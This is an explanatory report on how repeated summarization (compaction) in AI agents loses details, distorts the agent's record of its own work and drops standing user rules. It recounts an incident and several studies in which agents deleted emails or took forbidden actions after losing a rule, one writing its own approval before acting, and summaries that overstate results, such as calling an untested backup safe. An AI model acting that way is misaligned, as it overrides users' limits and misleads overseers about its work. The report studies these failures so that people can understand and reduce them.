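# How repeated summarization distorts an AI agent's memory and its record of itself

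## How an agent comes to depend on summaries of its own summaries

An AI agent is a program that carries out a task by repeatedly calling a large language model and executing the actions the model requests, such as reading a file or running a command. The model keeps nothing between calls, so each time the program must send it the instructions, the user's messages, the model's earlier replies, and the results of earlier actions. This history grows as the work goes on, but a model can take in only a limited amount of text at once (its context window). The program therefore replaces the older history with a shorter version, usually a summary written by the model. Engineers call this compaction. When the text grows long again, the model summarizes that summary together with whatever has happened since. After weeks of work, an agent may be acting on a text whose oldest parts have been compacted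 many times.

### Why agents shorten their history

Context windows have become large, but agents still fill them. Anthropic's model Claude Fable 5 accepts 1,000,000 tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one), but Factory, a company that sells coding agents, says the full transcript of a very long session runs to millions of tokens. A model's reasoning also gets worse as its input gets longer, an effect engineers call context rot, so agents often compact their context well before they reach the limit.

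Agents commonly keep the whole transcript on disk, so in principle a program could have the model write a fresh summary from it for every call. *Context Compaction Theory* (Tirmazi, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) calculates what this would cost on Fable 5. Reading 800,000 tokens of history at $10 per million costs $8, and writing a 100,000-token summary at $50 per million adds $5, so the agent would spend $13 before answering each message. At about 65 tokens a second, the writing alone would take some 26 minutes. Redoing the summary only when the agent's window fills would be far cheaper, but the stored transcript soon outgrows the window, and then no single call can read it. Deployed agents, including Codex (OpenAI's coding agent), Claude Code, Gemini CLI and Cursor, use the cheaper method of carrying the compacted text forward, and each later compaction builds on the previous summary.

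### One compaction, step by step

The program tracks how many tokens it is sending and summarizes the conversation when the number crosses a threshold. Codex sets the threshold below the size of the context window so that the whole conversation still fits when it is summarized. Anthropic's *Compaction* gives a default threshold of 150,000 input tokens for the company's automatic service for developers. UK AISI's *Compaction* gives a default of 90% of the window for Inspect, the model-testing tool of Britain's AI Security Institute. Anthropic's more recent *Compaction overview* recommends a version in which the developer's own program decides when to summarize.

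The program then makes the summarizing call, sending the model the entire conversation with a fixed request attached. In Anthropic's automatic service, the default request is to record anything helpful, "including the state, next steps, learnings etc.", with a warning that the summary will replace the raw history. The model gets no more specific guidance on what to keep unless the developer writes a different request. It also has to choose before anyone knows which detail a later step will need.

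The program then replaces the old messages with the summary in what it sends. The system prompt, a fixed block of instructions that opens every call, does not change. Some services can keep the last few turns word for word and summarize only older material. In OpenAI's version for developers, the summary is an encrypted item, sometimes alongside a few items from the old history. People cannot read the encrypted item, so developers have no direct way to check what the summary kept.

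*Automatic context compaction* (Navid, 2025), a tutorial for Anthropic's developers, shows a small run along with its summaries. A customer-service agent works through five support tickets with the compaction threshold set deliberately low, at 5,000 tokens. After two tickets, the program condenses 15 messages into one summary, and the input shrinks from 5,661 tokens to 2,087. The model no longer receives the help articles the agent looked up or the full text of the replies it drafted. It also loses the original wording of the user's instructions, because the program replaced the first message along with the rest. The summary keeps a few lines about each ticket, including the tracking number that the first customer had reported as invalid.

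Two tickets later the program compacts again. The model no longer has the messages about the first two tickets, so it rewrites its own earlier summary of them. The new version omits the tracking number and the names of the two products that the warehouse had mixed up in the second order. Navid considers some loss of detail acceptable when the agent needs only a record of completed tickets, and for this job that seems right. But the model can now get the tracking number only if the agent looks up the ticket again. A later compaction can discard more of the original, but it cannot recover anything without going back to the source. Codex displays a warning to users that "long threads and multiple compactions can cause the model to be less accurate."

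### Notes that outlive the session

Compaction shortens the working history of one task. Many agents also write memory notes, which they store and reread in later sessions. Codex can keep notes about a user's preferences, recurring workflows and known pitfalls, though OpenAI's *Memories* advises teams not to make them the only place for rules that must always apply. Notes can also grow too large. According to Anthropic's documentation, Claude Code loads only the first 200 lines or 25KB of its automatic notes into the conversation. Stored notes also accumulate duplicates and contradictions if nobody tidies them. The usual solution is consolidation, which means rewriting or merging the stored notes.

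In May 2026 Anthropic announced "dreaming", a scheduled form of consolidation that SiliconANGLE (2026) reported from the company's developer conference. Anthropic's *Dreams* describes a job that takes an existing store of notes and the transcripts of 1 to 100 past sessions and produces a new store. The job merges duplicates, replaces stale or contradicted entries with the latest value, and adds new insights. It leaves the old store unchanged, so a person can compare the two and discard the new one. A developer can steer the emphasis, but an instruction to correct one particular sentence generally has no effect, because the model writes the new store from the inputs instead of editing the old text line by line.

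The two processes also affect each other. Just before a compaction, Inspect can warn a model to save notes, and a note that an agent writes late in a long task may be based on a working history that has already been partly summarized.

The new insights that a dream adds are an example of reflection, in which an agent draws general statements from stored events. *Memory for Autonomous LLM Agents* (Du, 2026) gives the example of a user who corrects a date format on 5 January, 12 January and 1 February, after which the agent stores the statement that this user prefers the day before the month. *Generative Agents* (Park et al., 2023) used reflection in a simulated town of 25 characters. The system stored each character's observations with a time and an importance score, and the model periodically drew broader conclusions from them. A reflection takes up less space than the events behind it, but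 it also covers cases that have not come up. The user may have wanted that date format only on one client's invoices, and if the agent has discarded the three dated events, it has nothing left to check the general statement against. Du treats reflection as part of consolidation and calls the usual methods fragile and hard to validate.

### Three ways to update a summary

How often an early event gets rewritten depends on what the program does with the old summary when new material arrives.

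In the simplest scheme, the model receives the old summary along with recent events and writes a new summary of both. Navid's ticket agent works this way. The model rewrites an event from before the first compaction at every compaction, so after *n* compactions that event has been rewritten *n* times. An event that falls between compaction *k* − 1 and compaction *k* has been rewritten *n* − *k* + 1 times. The oldest material has therefore been rewritten the most, and in many tasks it includes the user's original request.

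Factory's software instead summarizes only the span of history that is leaving the context window and merges the result into the existing summary, which has fixed sections for the user's intent, file changes, decisions and next steps. Ideally, an early event goes through the model only once. But a summary that only gains text will eventually fill the window, and each time the software trims the old part, the event goes through another rewrite. If a program merges the summaries by appending new lines, the old sentences stay the same, but if a model writes out the whole merged summary, it may reword them every time. Factory contends that rewriting the whole summary causes drift. The number of rewrites alone makes this plausible, but the company is comparing its own product with its competitors'.

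The remaining scheme stores separate entries instead of a single running text. An agent or a person can edit one entry without changing the others, so an early event is rewritten once when the agent records it and again only when that entry is edited. In Anthropic's *Built-in memory for Claude Managed Agents*, the entries are files, with a log of which agent and session each one came from and a way to restore earlier versions. A consolidation pass over the whole store removes part of this advantage because it may rewrite any entry.

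| Scheme | What the model writes at each update | Rewrites of a first-day event after ten updates |
|---|---|---|
| Write anew | The whole summary, from the old summary and recent events | 10 |
| Merge | A summary of the newly removed span | 1, plus one for each trimming or rewording of the old text |
| Edit entries | Only the entries that need a change | 1, plus one for each edit or consolidation that changes the entry |

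These figures count opportunities for error and don't measure how often errors occur. A careful model might copy a sentence faithfully ten times, while a careless one might distort it on the first attempt.

### Omission, distortion and drift

Take an invented case. An agent looks after a company's website. It runs a backup, which times out on the first attempt and finishes on the second, and it does not test whether the files can be restored. The user also tells it to ask her before it deletes anything from the archive folder. That is a standing instruction, a rule meant to hold for the whole session. Three successive summaries might read:

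1. "Backup finished on second attempt, restore not tested. Ask user before deleting from archive."
2. "Backup finished. Ask user about archive."
3. "Site is safely backed up. User cares about the archive."

An omission is something in the history that is missing from the summary. The first summary omits the timeout, and the second omits the untested restore. A distortion is a claim in the summary that the history does not support, like the word "safely" in the third. Drift is change that accumulates in one direction over successive rewrites. Here, the backup is described first as untested, then only as finished, and then as safe. If one summary had made the backup sound more reliable than it was and the next had made it sound less reliable, both would contain distortions, but there would be no drift.

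In the example, an omission also turns into a distortion. The second summary's account of the backup is entirely true, but it leaves out the doubt about the restore. Whoever writes the third summary can then easily change "finished" to "safe" without knowing there was any doubt.

A program can avoid this by never rewording anything. It can drop all but the latest turns, which OpenAI's *Context Engineering* (2025), a recipe the company has since archived, calls trimming. It can also delete old tool results by rule, one of the options in Anthropic's *Context editing*. Both methods leave gaps, sometimes bad ones, but neither adds a new sentence to the record. Summaries keep more of the distant past, but OpenAI warned in its recipe that a false statement in one summary can contaminate what follows.

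### Chains of retelling

Psychologists have a much older method for studying how a text changes when it is repeatedly retold. In *Remembering* (1932), the British psychologist Frederic Bartlett had one person read a story and reproduce it from memory, then gave that version to a second person, and so on. He called this procedure serial reproduction. He also had individuals reproduce the same story several times. Serial reproduction experiments are now called transmission chains, and researchers run them with language models as well as people. Each participant or model gets only the previous version and passes on its own.

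An agent rewriting its memory is more like a chain of people passing on a story than one person retelling it. In Bartlett's experiments, the people who retold a story several times had each read the original. A model writing a second summary retains nothing from the call in which it wrote the first, so it is roughly in the position of the second person in the chain, who had read only the first person's version.

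Chain experiments differ from a working agent's situation in ways that affect how far their results carry over. Most of the experimental chains are closed, meaning that nothing new arrives between one version and the next, whereas an agent's chain is open because every rewrite has to fit in new events. Those events compete with old material for space, but they can also correct it. If the agent happens to test the restore next week, for example, it can replace the word "safely" with the test result. The instructions also differ, because people in a chain try to reproduce the text, while an agent's model is usually asked to keep what helps the task.

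### The agent's stored picture of itself

An agent's stored self-picture is everything it stores about itself. It contains stated traits and values, such as "I am careful with customer data"; a record of what the agent did, such as which files it changed and which tests it ran; and its commitments, meaning what it has promised to do and which limits it has accepted.

Summarization probably rewrites some of these parts more than others. Developers who want an agent to have a certain character often describe it in the system prompt, which compaction doesn't change. The record and the commitments arise during the work, so they are in the history that the summary replaces. A sample summary request in Navid's tutorial covers completed work and promises made to the user, but not the agent's traits. The model can still add statements about traits. In the tutorial's other demonstration, the model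 answers three questions about Python, and its summary credits it with a "consistent teaching approach" and lists a detail that it should always include in examples. The next call receives this description of how the agent teaches without the three answers behind it.

In the support-ticket run, a commitment disappeared from the agent's record. The first summary noted that the drafted reply to the second customer said the logistics team would arrange the correct item and return instructions. After the second compaction, the summary still listed the ticket as complete, with its category and team, but omitted what the agent had told the customer. This caused no harm because the ticket was closed and the reply existed elsewhere. In a longer task, the agent might have to keep that promise itself while working from a record that omitted it. Du describes a general loop in which the agent's decisions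 determine what goes into memory, memory shapes the next decision, and one bad entry can keep affecting the agent's behavior for many steps.

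## Which details disappear, and how fast

In the support-ticket run, the second compaction dropped a tracking number, two product names and a promise to a customer. No later summary in that run could have restored them. A theorem from information theory explains why. Experiments with repeated rewriting show which details disappear first and how long the losses continue.

### Why a summary of a summary cannot regain information

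The theorem is the data-processing inequality. Let X be the original history, S₁ the first summary, and S₂ a summary that the model writes from S₁ alone. The mutual information I(X; S) is the amount that a text S reveals about X. Its unit is the bit, which is the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely. The inequality is:

I(X; S₂) ≤ I(X; S₁)

Each summary of a summary contains no more information about the history than the one before it. For example, if a tracking number ending in 17 and one ending in 71 would both be summarized as "customer reported an invalid tracking number", the model that rewrites this line gets the same input in either case, so its output can't depend on which number the customer gave.

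This holds only while the model works from the summary alone and the agent doesn't look up the ticket again. The model can still fill gaps with guesses from general knowledge, so a later summary may look more detailed than an earlier one, and some of the guesses will be right. But the model would have made the same guesses whatever the customer had said. The inequality also doesn't determine how fast details disappear, since a model that copied its old summary word for word would lose nothing.

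Colaco and Lahjouji (2026), in *What to Keep, What to Forget*, calculate how often an agent with too little memory must answer wrongly. Suppose someone later asks a question Q whose correct answer is Y. H(Y | Q) is the number of bits it takes to specify the answer to someone who knows the question, |Y| is the number of possible answers, and B is the number of bits the memory holds. When B is smaller than the amount of information the answer requires from the history, the error rate P satisfies:

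P ≥ (H(Y | Q) − B − 1) / log₂ |Y|

Fano's inequality, a standard result, links missing information to wrong answers. Suppose the answer is a locker number from 1 to 1,024, with every number equally likely. Specifying it takes 10 bits, because 2¹⁰ = 1,024. If the memory keeps only 4 of those bits, the agent's error rate is at least (10 − 4 − 1)/10 = 0.5, however good its model is.

The true error rate can be far higher than this minimum. If the 4 bits narrow the number down to a group of 64 lockers, the agent's best guess is right once in 64 tries. If the memory instead keeps the whole number in 4 cases out of 10 and nothing in the other 6, it also holds 4 bits on average, but the agent is wrong about 60% of the time. Text summaries are probably closer to the second case, since a summary usually either contains a tracking number or doesn't.

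The bound also explains why summarization damages exact values more than the gist. Recording whether a ticket is open or closed takes one bit, so a short summary can hold many such facts. A long order number takes dozens of bits and is useless if the summary keeps only half of it.

Colaco and Lahjouji also estimate how many extra bits a summary needs when it is written before the question is known. Their estimate is roughly the entropy of the question, which is the number of bits needed to specify it. That looks too low when the facts are unrelated. Keeping twelve unrelated 10-bit numbers takes 120 bits, while a writer who knew which one mattered would need only 10. The difference is 110 bits, but the entropy of a choice among twelve equally likely questions is only about 3.6 bits.

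### A test with twelve facts

Colaco and Lahjouji predict that an agent's error will grow faster than linearly with the number of compactions when each summary overwrites the last, but will stay flat when the agent can fetch the original text. They tested this on one consumer graphics card with Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, a very small model by current standards. The model read a long document in chunks, with twelve facts scattered through it, each a key paired with a value. The program compacted the model's working memory at intervals, and at the end the model had to give all twelve values.

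In one condition, a summary written by the model replaced the working memory at every compaction. Recall ranged from 0.33 to 0.56 and was lowest when the program compacted most often. In the other condition, the program archived every chunk and fetched the relevant one when the question came. Recall stayed near 0.95 at every compaction frequency. The archive takes up more disk space as the history grows, so the two conditions are equal only in how much text they give the model.

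This is good evidence that overwriting reduces recall, at least for a small model, but it doesn't show that the error grows faster than linearly with the number of compactions. Linear growth would raise the error in proportion to the number of compactions. The error rate with overwritten summaries, which is one minus recall, ranges only from 0.44 to 0.67, an increase of about half at most. The error therefore grew more slowly than the number of compactions, unless the busiest setting had less than about one and a half times as many compactions as the quietest. The figures fit a large early loss followed by smaller ones at least as well as they fit an accelerating loss.

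### One hundred retellings of a news article

A longer chain shows more clearly how detail loss progresses. In *Lost Before Translation*, Ghafouri and Ferrara (2026) ran transmission chains on Google's Gemini 3.0 Flash, with a new call to the model at every step. They told the model that the text came from an AI agent and instructed it to "Share the important parts of this information with the next AI agent" and write only its message.

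Ghafouri and Ferrara ran 100 independent chains of 100 steps from each starting text. They left the temperature, which controls how much the model's wording varies from call to call, at its default of 1, so chains that began with the same text could diverge. After step 100, they used one more call to ask the model to share the text with a human reader. They used the same procedure in five studies, on factual detail, expressed certainty, multiple viewpoints, political arguments and emotional content.

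Study 1, on factual detail, started from an invented 195-word news article. In it, the City of Riverside plans to spend $4.7 million renovating three libraries. The council approves the plan 6 to 3, the library director praises it, and a councilman who voted against it warns of cost overruns. A survey finds 62% of residents in favor. Ghafouri and Ferrara marked 26 elements in the article, including names, dates, amounts, quotations and hedges, and counted how many remained after each step.

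By step 100, an average of 8.8 elements (34%) remained. Most of the loss came within the first 20 steps, after which the count settled at around nine. The text shrank to about 50 words, but its overall meaning stayed fairly close to the original, with a similarity score of 0.78, so the model had mostly deleted details rather than replacing them.

The half-life in the table is the number of steps it takes for half of the details of a kind to disappear.

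| Kind of detail | Share left at step 100 | Half-life in steps |
|---|---|---|
| Place name | 100% | over 100 |
| Name of organization | 50% | over 100 |
| Sum of money, quantities | over 50% | over 100 |
| Dates, vote count, names of people | 25% to 50% | 7 to 57 |
| Percentages, claims, hedges, quotations, durations | under 25% | 1 to 3 |

A reader of the final summary still learns that Riverside is spending millions on its libraries, but most of the details needed to judge the plan are gone, including who objected and why. An agent's notes could lose similar details, such as which test supported a conclusion or who asked for a change.

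The extra call for a human reader barely raised the average, from 8.7 elements to 8.8, as the data-processing inequality would suggest. Asking for a fuller or friendlier version does not help when the model has only the 50 words to work from.

Some of the loss comes from the prompt, because a model told to pass on "the important parts" a hundred times is following instructions when it cuts details. Compaction prompts also ask the model to select, but they usually ask for the state of the work and the next steps, so their summaries might keep different details. Study 1 used one article, one model and one prompt. Ghafouri and Ferrara expect other models to keep details selectively too, but the order in which details disappear could well change with the task.

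### What readers made of the end texts

For each study, Ghafouri and Ferrara recruited about 200 people online. Some read an original text and others read the final version from a chain. Readers of the original library article answered four factual questions with 81% accuracy, compared with 42% for readers of the final version. Among readers of the final version, 88% knew the level of public support and 78% knew the cost, but only 2% knew how many jobs the project would create and 1% could identify the councilman who objected.

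These answers don't fully match the pattern in the table of survival by kind. Percentages generally survived poorly, but the one that measured support for the plan was preserved. Almost no reader could give the number of jobs, even though quantities generally survived well. A detail's closeness to the main point of the story seems to matter at least as much as whether it is a number or a name.

Readers sensed that the end version of the library article left something out. They rated it 2.86 for giving sufficient information, on a scale from 1 to 7, compared with 3.49 for the original. Support for the project hardly differed between the two versions.

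By contrast, readers found the final versions of the texts about artificial sweeteners, which came from the study of certainty, more credible than the originals. The rating rose from 3.78 to 4.42 for a very cautious text and from 3.42 to 4.31 for a very assertive one. The originals were deliberately extreme, one full of hedges and the other full of absolute claims, so a more moderate version could easily read better. The result doesn't show that people would trust a degraded summary over an ordinary, well-written source.

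Readers also noticed when a text had lost viewpoints. Their agreement that a text on data privacy gave a fair account of several perspectives fell from 5.90 to 4.85. For a text on whether a university should host a controversial speaker, the rating for fairness to both sides fell from 6.46 to 4.46. Readers of the final version supported the speaker's visit about as much as other readers did, but were less confident in their position. Readers also found personal posts less genuine after the chain.

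### Why one loss rate does not fit

No single loss rate, such as "each rewrite loses 5% of the details", describes the chains in Study 1. If every element had the same chance r of surviving each step, the share left after t steps would be r to the power t. With 34% left at step 20, r²⁰ = 0.34, so r is about 0.947, a loss of just over 5% per step. At that rate, the share left at step 100 would be r¹⁰⁰ = 0.34⁵, or about 0.5%. That is roughly a tenth of one element, but the chains still held 8.8 elements at step 100.

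Fitting the rate to step 100 instead gives a loss of about 1.1% per step. That rate matches the 34% left at the end, but it would leave 21 elements at step 20, when the chains actually had about nine.

A mixture model does better. In it, 34% of the elements are durable and never lost, and the rest are fragile, with a half-life of two steps.

| | Elements left at step 20 | Elements left at step 100 |
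|---|---|---|
| Observed | about 9 | 8.8 |
| Constant rate, fitted to step 20 | 8.8 | 0.1 |
| Constant rate, fitted to step 100 | 21.0 | 8.8 |
| Mixture of durable and fragile elements | 8.9 | 8.8 |

Two adjustable numbers can always match two observations, so the fit alone is weak evidence for the mixture. The half-lives that Ghafouri and Ferrara measured for each kind of detail are better evidence, because they range from one step to more than a hundred. But the mixture is too simple, since dates and people's names have half-lives between those extremes.

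An element might also last for more than one reason. It could be central to the story, as Riverside is, so the model keeps it in any version. Or the text could have become so short that the model has nothing left to cut and copies what is there. The vote count suggests the second explanation, because it was still present in 30% of the chains at step 100, although every chain began with the same article and used the same prompt. In some chains it probably got into the short version by luck and then stayed there.

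Details that last because they are central should also last in an agent's memory, but those that last only because the text has stopped shrinking may not, since an agent's summary has to make room for new events at every rewrite.

### When new material keeps arriving

Ghafouri and Ferrara's chains take in no new information between rewrites, but a working agent's summary has to absorb new details every session. Suppose the summary has room for 30 details and each session brings 3 new ones. If the model drops 3 of the 33 at random, an old detail has a 91% chance (30/33) of surviving each rewrite, a 39% chance of lasting 10 sessions, and less than a 1% chance of lasting 50. Under these assumptions, the chance of survival never levels off. A detail avoids this decline only if the model ranks it above the new ones every time.

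The study of political arguments gives some evidence of this kind of competition. Ghafouri and Ferrara sent each argument down a chain alone and also sent four of them together in one text. An environmental argument for denser housing kept 34% of its key ideas alone and 14% when it shared the text. The free-speech argument for hosting the speaker kept more when it shared the text, 27% compared with 18% alone. On average, sharing a text lowered the share of key ideas kept by 15 percentage points for the less persuasive arguments and 3 for the more persuasive ones, though with only eight arguments that difference could be due to chance (p = 0.13).

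Zhu, Ro and colleagues (2026), in *Your Agents Are Aging Too*, tested open chains directly by simulating a user's conversations with an assistant over 50 sessions, about 122,000 tokens in all. They planted facts about the user in the first eight sessions and then asked about them at ten checkpoints. In one of the memory systems they tested, the model rewrites its whole memory after each session, using the old memory and the new conversation. The model is prompted to preserve every name, number and date. The summary's word limit is 2% of the word count of the history it covers, with a minimum of 50 and a maximum of 4,000. If the summary exceeds the limit by more than 10%, the model gets one more try, and then the program cuts any excess from the end.

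A detail can move toward the end of the summary as it grows, then be lost when the program cuts a summary that is too long. In session 4 of a conversation summarized by OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna, a user mentions being loyal to an invented skincare brand, VelvetEssence, and never brings it up again. After session 8 the summary is 340 words long, and the line about the brand starts at word 136, or 40% of the way through. By session 30 the summary has grown to 1,255 words, and the line starts at word 1,164, or 93% of the way through. In each of the next five sessions, the model writes too much even on its second try, so the program cuts between 159 and 630 words from the end, and by session 35 the summary no longer mentions the brand.

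By then the model had rewritten the line more than 25 times and barely changed its wording. In a closed chain, the brand would have counted as durable. It disappeared because the summary grew faster than its allowance and the line happened to be where the program cut. A program that trimmed summaries differently might have kept the brand but would have had to remove something else. Any line near the end could be lost the same way, including a rule the user had set.

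The agent's answers didn't reliably reveal the loss. At sessions 35 and 40 it replied that the brand was not specified. At session 45 it named a different brand, and at session 50 it said it didn't have the information.

Zhu and colleagues also measured how many of the planted facts were missing from memory at session 50. The figures include facts that never entered memory and facts that later rewriting removed.

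| What the system does with its memory | GPT-4o mini | GPT-6 Luna | Claude Haiku 4.5 | Claude Haiku 5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rewrites the whole summary after each session | 88% | 56% | 22% | 60% |
| Keeps the latest session and folds older ones into a summary | 88% | 97% | 30% | 88% |
| Adds, edits and deletes separate notes | 76% | 9% | 17% | 1% |
| Keeps the raw conversations and searches them | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

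With Claude Haiku 5.5 and the system that folds older sessions into a summary, the agent answered 91% of the questions about these facts correctly at session 8 but 8% at session 50. The plateau at about a third therefore does not hold in every setting. The budget in this benchmark grew with the history, so an agent with a fixed budget would face more pressure to drop details.

The table also shows that the amount lost depends heavily on which model writes the memory, and newer models don't always lose less. Haiku 5.5 lost more than Haiku 4.5 in both systems that write summaries, although Zhu and colleagues tested Haiku 4.5 on fewer histories. In another experiment, they replaced the model maintaining the memory when it reached session 30. When Haiku 5.5 took over a folded summary that Haiku 4.5 had built, the share of early facts still in memory at session 50 was 64 percentage points lower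 than in a matching run without the switch.

Loss can also be sudden. In one run, GPT-4o mini kept separate notes, which should protect old entries from constant rewriting. After session 24, a single update deleted 86 notes and left 5. Averaging over many runs smooths out such events, but the user of a single agent may see nothing wrong for weeks and then find most of its memory gone.

Sometimes a detail survives but loses its connection to other details. Zhu and colleagues planted the fact that a user's budget app, PennyTrack, works with a bank named ZephyrBank. Mem0, a memory system that extracts separate facts from conversations, stored one entry about PennyTrack and another in which someone asks where ZephyrBank is based, but no entry linked the two. Counting the surviving names would not have revealed this loss. When asked which bank the app works with, the agent named the bank linked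 to another person's app.

Open chains do not always decay. Liu, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Meta-Cognitive Memory Policy Optimization for Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, trained models to write good running summaries. They rewarded both correct final answers and summaries that left the model less uncertain about how far the task had progressed and what it still needed to find out. The agent then answered questions that combine several facts scattered through long stretches of irrelevant text, while keeping only a summary of limited size. Their 14-billion-parameter model scored 82.16 with 7,000 tokens of text and 79.77 with 1.75 million. A similar model rewarded only for the final answer also held up well, going from 80.47 to 78.91. Qwen2.5-14B-1M, which read the text directly, without a running summary, fell from 60.16 at 7,000 tokens to zero at 896,000.

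A summary of limited size can therefore keep a few facts through a very large amount of new material. But the agent in this test was looking for the answer to a known question, and most of the new material was irrelevant to it, so little else needed space in the summary. For the simulated assistant, nothing in session 4 indicated that someone would later ask about a skincare brand. A working agent is between these two cases, because it can favor details that obviously serve its current task but can't predict which of the others it will need in a later session.

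## Loss of standing instructions and limits

A model summarizing unfinished work has much less reason to keep a standing instruction such as "ask me before deleting anything" than the name of the file being edited, because the agent can continue the task without the instruction. Four studies from 2026 measured how often compaction removes such rules, and three also checked whether agents then broke the rules.

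### The deleted inbox

In February 2026 Summer Yue, a director of alignment at Meta's AI lab, described on X how OpenClaw, an open-source agent that people can run on their own computers, had trashed and archived hundreds of her emails. She had asked it to check her inbox and suggest what to archive or delete, but "don't action until I tell you to" (Hindustan Times, *Meta AI safety researcher recalls moment OpenClaw agent deleted her emails*). This had worked for weeks on a small test inbox. Her real inbox was large enough to trigger compaction, and by her account the agent lost the instruction at that point. It kept deleting emails while she told it to stop, until she killed its processes.

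Yue's posts and screenshots are good evidence that the agent deleted the emails. The explanation that compaction caused the deletions is her own, and she wasn't sure it was complete. She had earlier gone through the agent's files to remove every instruction to be proactive, and she told another user she might have missed something, according to Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails*. When she later asked the agent whether it remembered her rule, it replied that it did and had violated it. But her question repeated the rule, so the reply is weak evidence of what was in the agent's context during the deletions.

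Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Context Compaction*, tested whether compaction could produce this result. They gave an agent running on OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss-120b a mailbox of 460 messages, or about 157,000 tokens. They asked it to suggest deletions and gave it nearly the same rule as Yue's. The agent had a working delete tool, which only the rule barred it from using. When the history passed 100,000 tokens, the program compacted it once with OpenClaw's summary request. A scripted user then sent messages such as "Keep going" but never gave permission to delete.

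Wang and colleagues produced 20 summaries this way and continued from each one five times. The agent had deleted nothing before compaction, but afterwards it deleted mail in 30 of the 100 continuations. It did so in 28 of the 75 continuations where the summary had lost the rule (37%) and in 2 of the 25 where the summary had kept it (8%). Since the 100 continuations come from only 20 summaries, the true rates could be quite different.

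Even when the scripted user repeated the missing rule in the first message after compaction, the agent deleted mail in 13 continuations. In one, it wrote its own statement of approval and then acted on it. In another, it asked for confirmation and called the delete tool at the same time. The summaries may be part of the reason. One summary left out the rule and also described the task as deleting promotional emails and spam, when the user had only asked for suggestions. Repeating the rule doesn't correct that distortion of the task.

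### Why summaries lose rules

Models are usually asked to summarize whatever will help the work continue. In *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly*, Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026) suggest that models therefore keep the information an agent needs to carry on with its task, but drop information it needs only to do the task correctly.

Rules also leave few traces in the history. File names and error messages recur as an agent works, but a user often states a rule only once. If the agent obeys a rule against deleting things, the history may contain no further mention of it. An agent can recover a forgotten file name by listing the folder, but it can't recover a rule that existed only in the conversation. It probably won't look for one either, because nothing in its context indicates that a rule is missing.

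To measure the loss, Wang and colleagues inserted one rule at a time into the first user message of a history of about 100,000 tokens. They used 15 rules, such as drafting emails without sending them, searching the web before every answer, and using metric units. The histories came from chats, tool-using agents and web research. After compaction, another model judged whether the rule was still there.

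On average, 17% of the rules survived. The study first circulated as *Lost in Compaction*, so the 17% quoted under that title is the same result. The average covers very different methods:

- Two methods that don't write summaries kept almost nothing. One keeps only the last five turns, and the other deletes individual words to shorten the text.
- Four combinations of a downloadable model and a summary request kept about 9% on average.
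- OpenAI's GPT-5.4 mini kept about 50%, from histories roughly twice as long. With OpenClaw's summary request, it kept 98% of the rules in research sessions but only 7% in chats.

The chats were an unusually hard test because Wang and colleagues built each one by joining more than a hundred separate conversations. A model might reasonably have assumed that a rule from the first conversation had lapsed, even though it began with "For the rest of this session". But retention was also poor in more natural histories, where no method kept more than 28.6% of 126 restrictions that people had written into real bug reports and feature requests for software projects.

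A summary can lose a rule even when the summary request mentions rules. OpenClaw's request includes a heading for constraints and preferences, yet 15 of the 20 inbox summaries lost the user's rule.

Rules were most likely to be lost when users set them at the start of a session. With the same request, gpt-oss-120b kept 36% of rules placed in the first user message of a tool-use session, 57% of those in the middle and 80% of those in the last message. A shortage of space can't explain this, because the rest of the history was the same in each case. The model may overlook an early instruction in a very long text, or it may treat the instruction as out of date. Wang and colleagues favor the explanation that models keep more of what is close to the summary request at the end. When they halved the length of the history, retention rose by 23 percentage points for rules in the first message and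 by 1 point for rules in the last.

Calling the rule an important constraint raised retention only from 24% to 38% in the same setup. Repeating a rule also helped, though the benefit leveled off at around 30 repetitions. Repetition also helped in the bug-report sessions, where agents sometimes restated a restriction while they worked. The method that keeps only the last five turns retained 17.5% of those sessions' restrictions, compared with less than 1% of the rules that Wang and colleagues had inserted in first messages.

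### What agents do without the rule

*Governance Decay* (Chen, 2026) measured how losing a rule changes an agent's actions. Each test session began with a rule, such as a ban on emailing anyone outside the company. The agent then did some harmless work before receiving a request that it could fulfil only by breaking the rule. A program checked the agent's final action for the forbidden effect, such as an outside address in the recipient field.

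Chen ran nine tasks on seven models, three times in each of seven conditions, for 1,323 episodes in total. Of these, 189 tested ordinary compaction. The rest were comparisons and tests of deliberate attacks and a defense. When the rule was fully visible, no agent broke it. After one compaction, agents broke it in 30% of episodes. When Chen never stated the rule, agents took the forbidden action in 47%.

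The rate after compaction ranged from 0% for GLM-5.1 to 59% for DeepSeek-V4-Flash and Kimi-K2.5. DeepSeek's rate was higher than its 37% with no rule. Chen suggests that a summary can make the forbidden request look like a normal part of the task, but each condition had only 27 episodes, so the difference between DeepSeek's two rates could be due to chance.

Across five of the models, agents broke the rule in 38% of the 315 episodes where the summary had lost it and in none of the 90 where the summary had kept it. In some of the 315 episodes, Chen had deliberately planted text to push the rule out of the summary, so the 38% doesn't reflect only accidental loss.

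A more direct experiment by Chen supports the same explanation. GLM-5.1 broke the rule in 60% of episodes when its summary omitted the rule, and in none when Chen restored the rule to the same summary. It also never broke the rule with the full history of about 5,900 tokens, so length alone was not the cause.

The model that writes the summary can matter more than the model that acts on it. GLM-5.1 broke 7% of rules when it worked from its own summaries and 53% when it worked from DeepSeek's. The acting model still made some difference. When both worked from DeepSeek's summaries, DeepSeek broke the rules in 93% of episodes and Claude Sonnet 4.6 in 33%.

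Losing a rule increased violations most when the model had no other reason to follow it. Violations rose by 50 percentage points for company rules, such as a spending limit or a required language for emails. They rose by only 6 points for general safety norms, such as not disclosing a customer's social security number, because models often follow these norms without being told to. A rule specific to one user or company depends much more on staying in the agent's context. When Chen placed company rules in the system prompt, which compaction leaves unchanged, violations did not rise.

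Chen's tight word limit on summaries made losses more likely. With a limit of 300 words, 88% of rules survived and agents broke 7%. With a limit of 15 words, 23% survived and agents broke 28%. But GLM-5.1's good result also depended on the setup. When Chen used LangMem, a ready-made component for summarizing an agent's history, GLM-5.1 broke the rule in 14 of 20 episodes.

An agent can also disregard a rule that is still somewhere in a very long history. In one of their tests, Wang and colleagues let gpt-oss-120b respond freely to a request that tested one of six rules:

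| What the model received | Share of responses that followed the rule |
|---|---|
| Full history of about 100,000 tokens, without the rule | 28% |
| Full history, with the rule in the first user message | 73% |
| Summary of the history that had contained the rule | 32% |
| Summary, with the rule added after it | 99.7% |

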